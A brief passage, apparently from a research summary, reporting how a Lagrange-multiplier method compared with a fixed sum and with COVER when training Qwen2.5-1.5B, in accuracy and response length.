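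One of the nine methods Lu and Jiang tested used Lagrange multipliers. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it ended at 44% accuracy, well above the fixed sum, but accuracy still fell at least 10 points from its peak. Its responses were three to four times as long as those from COVER, which ended at 42%.
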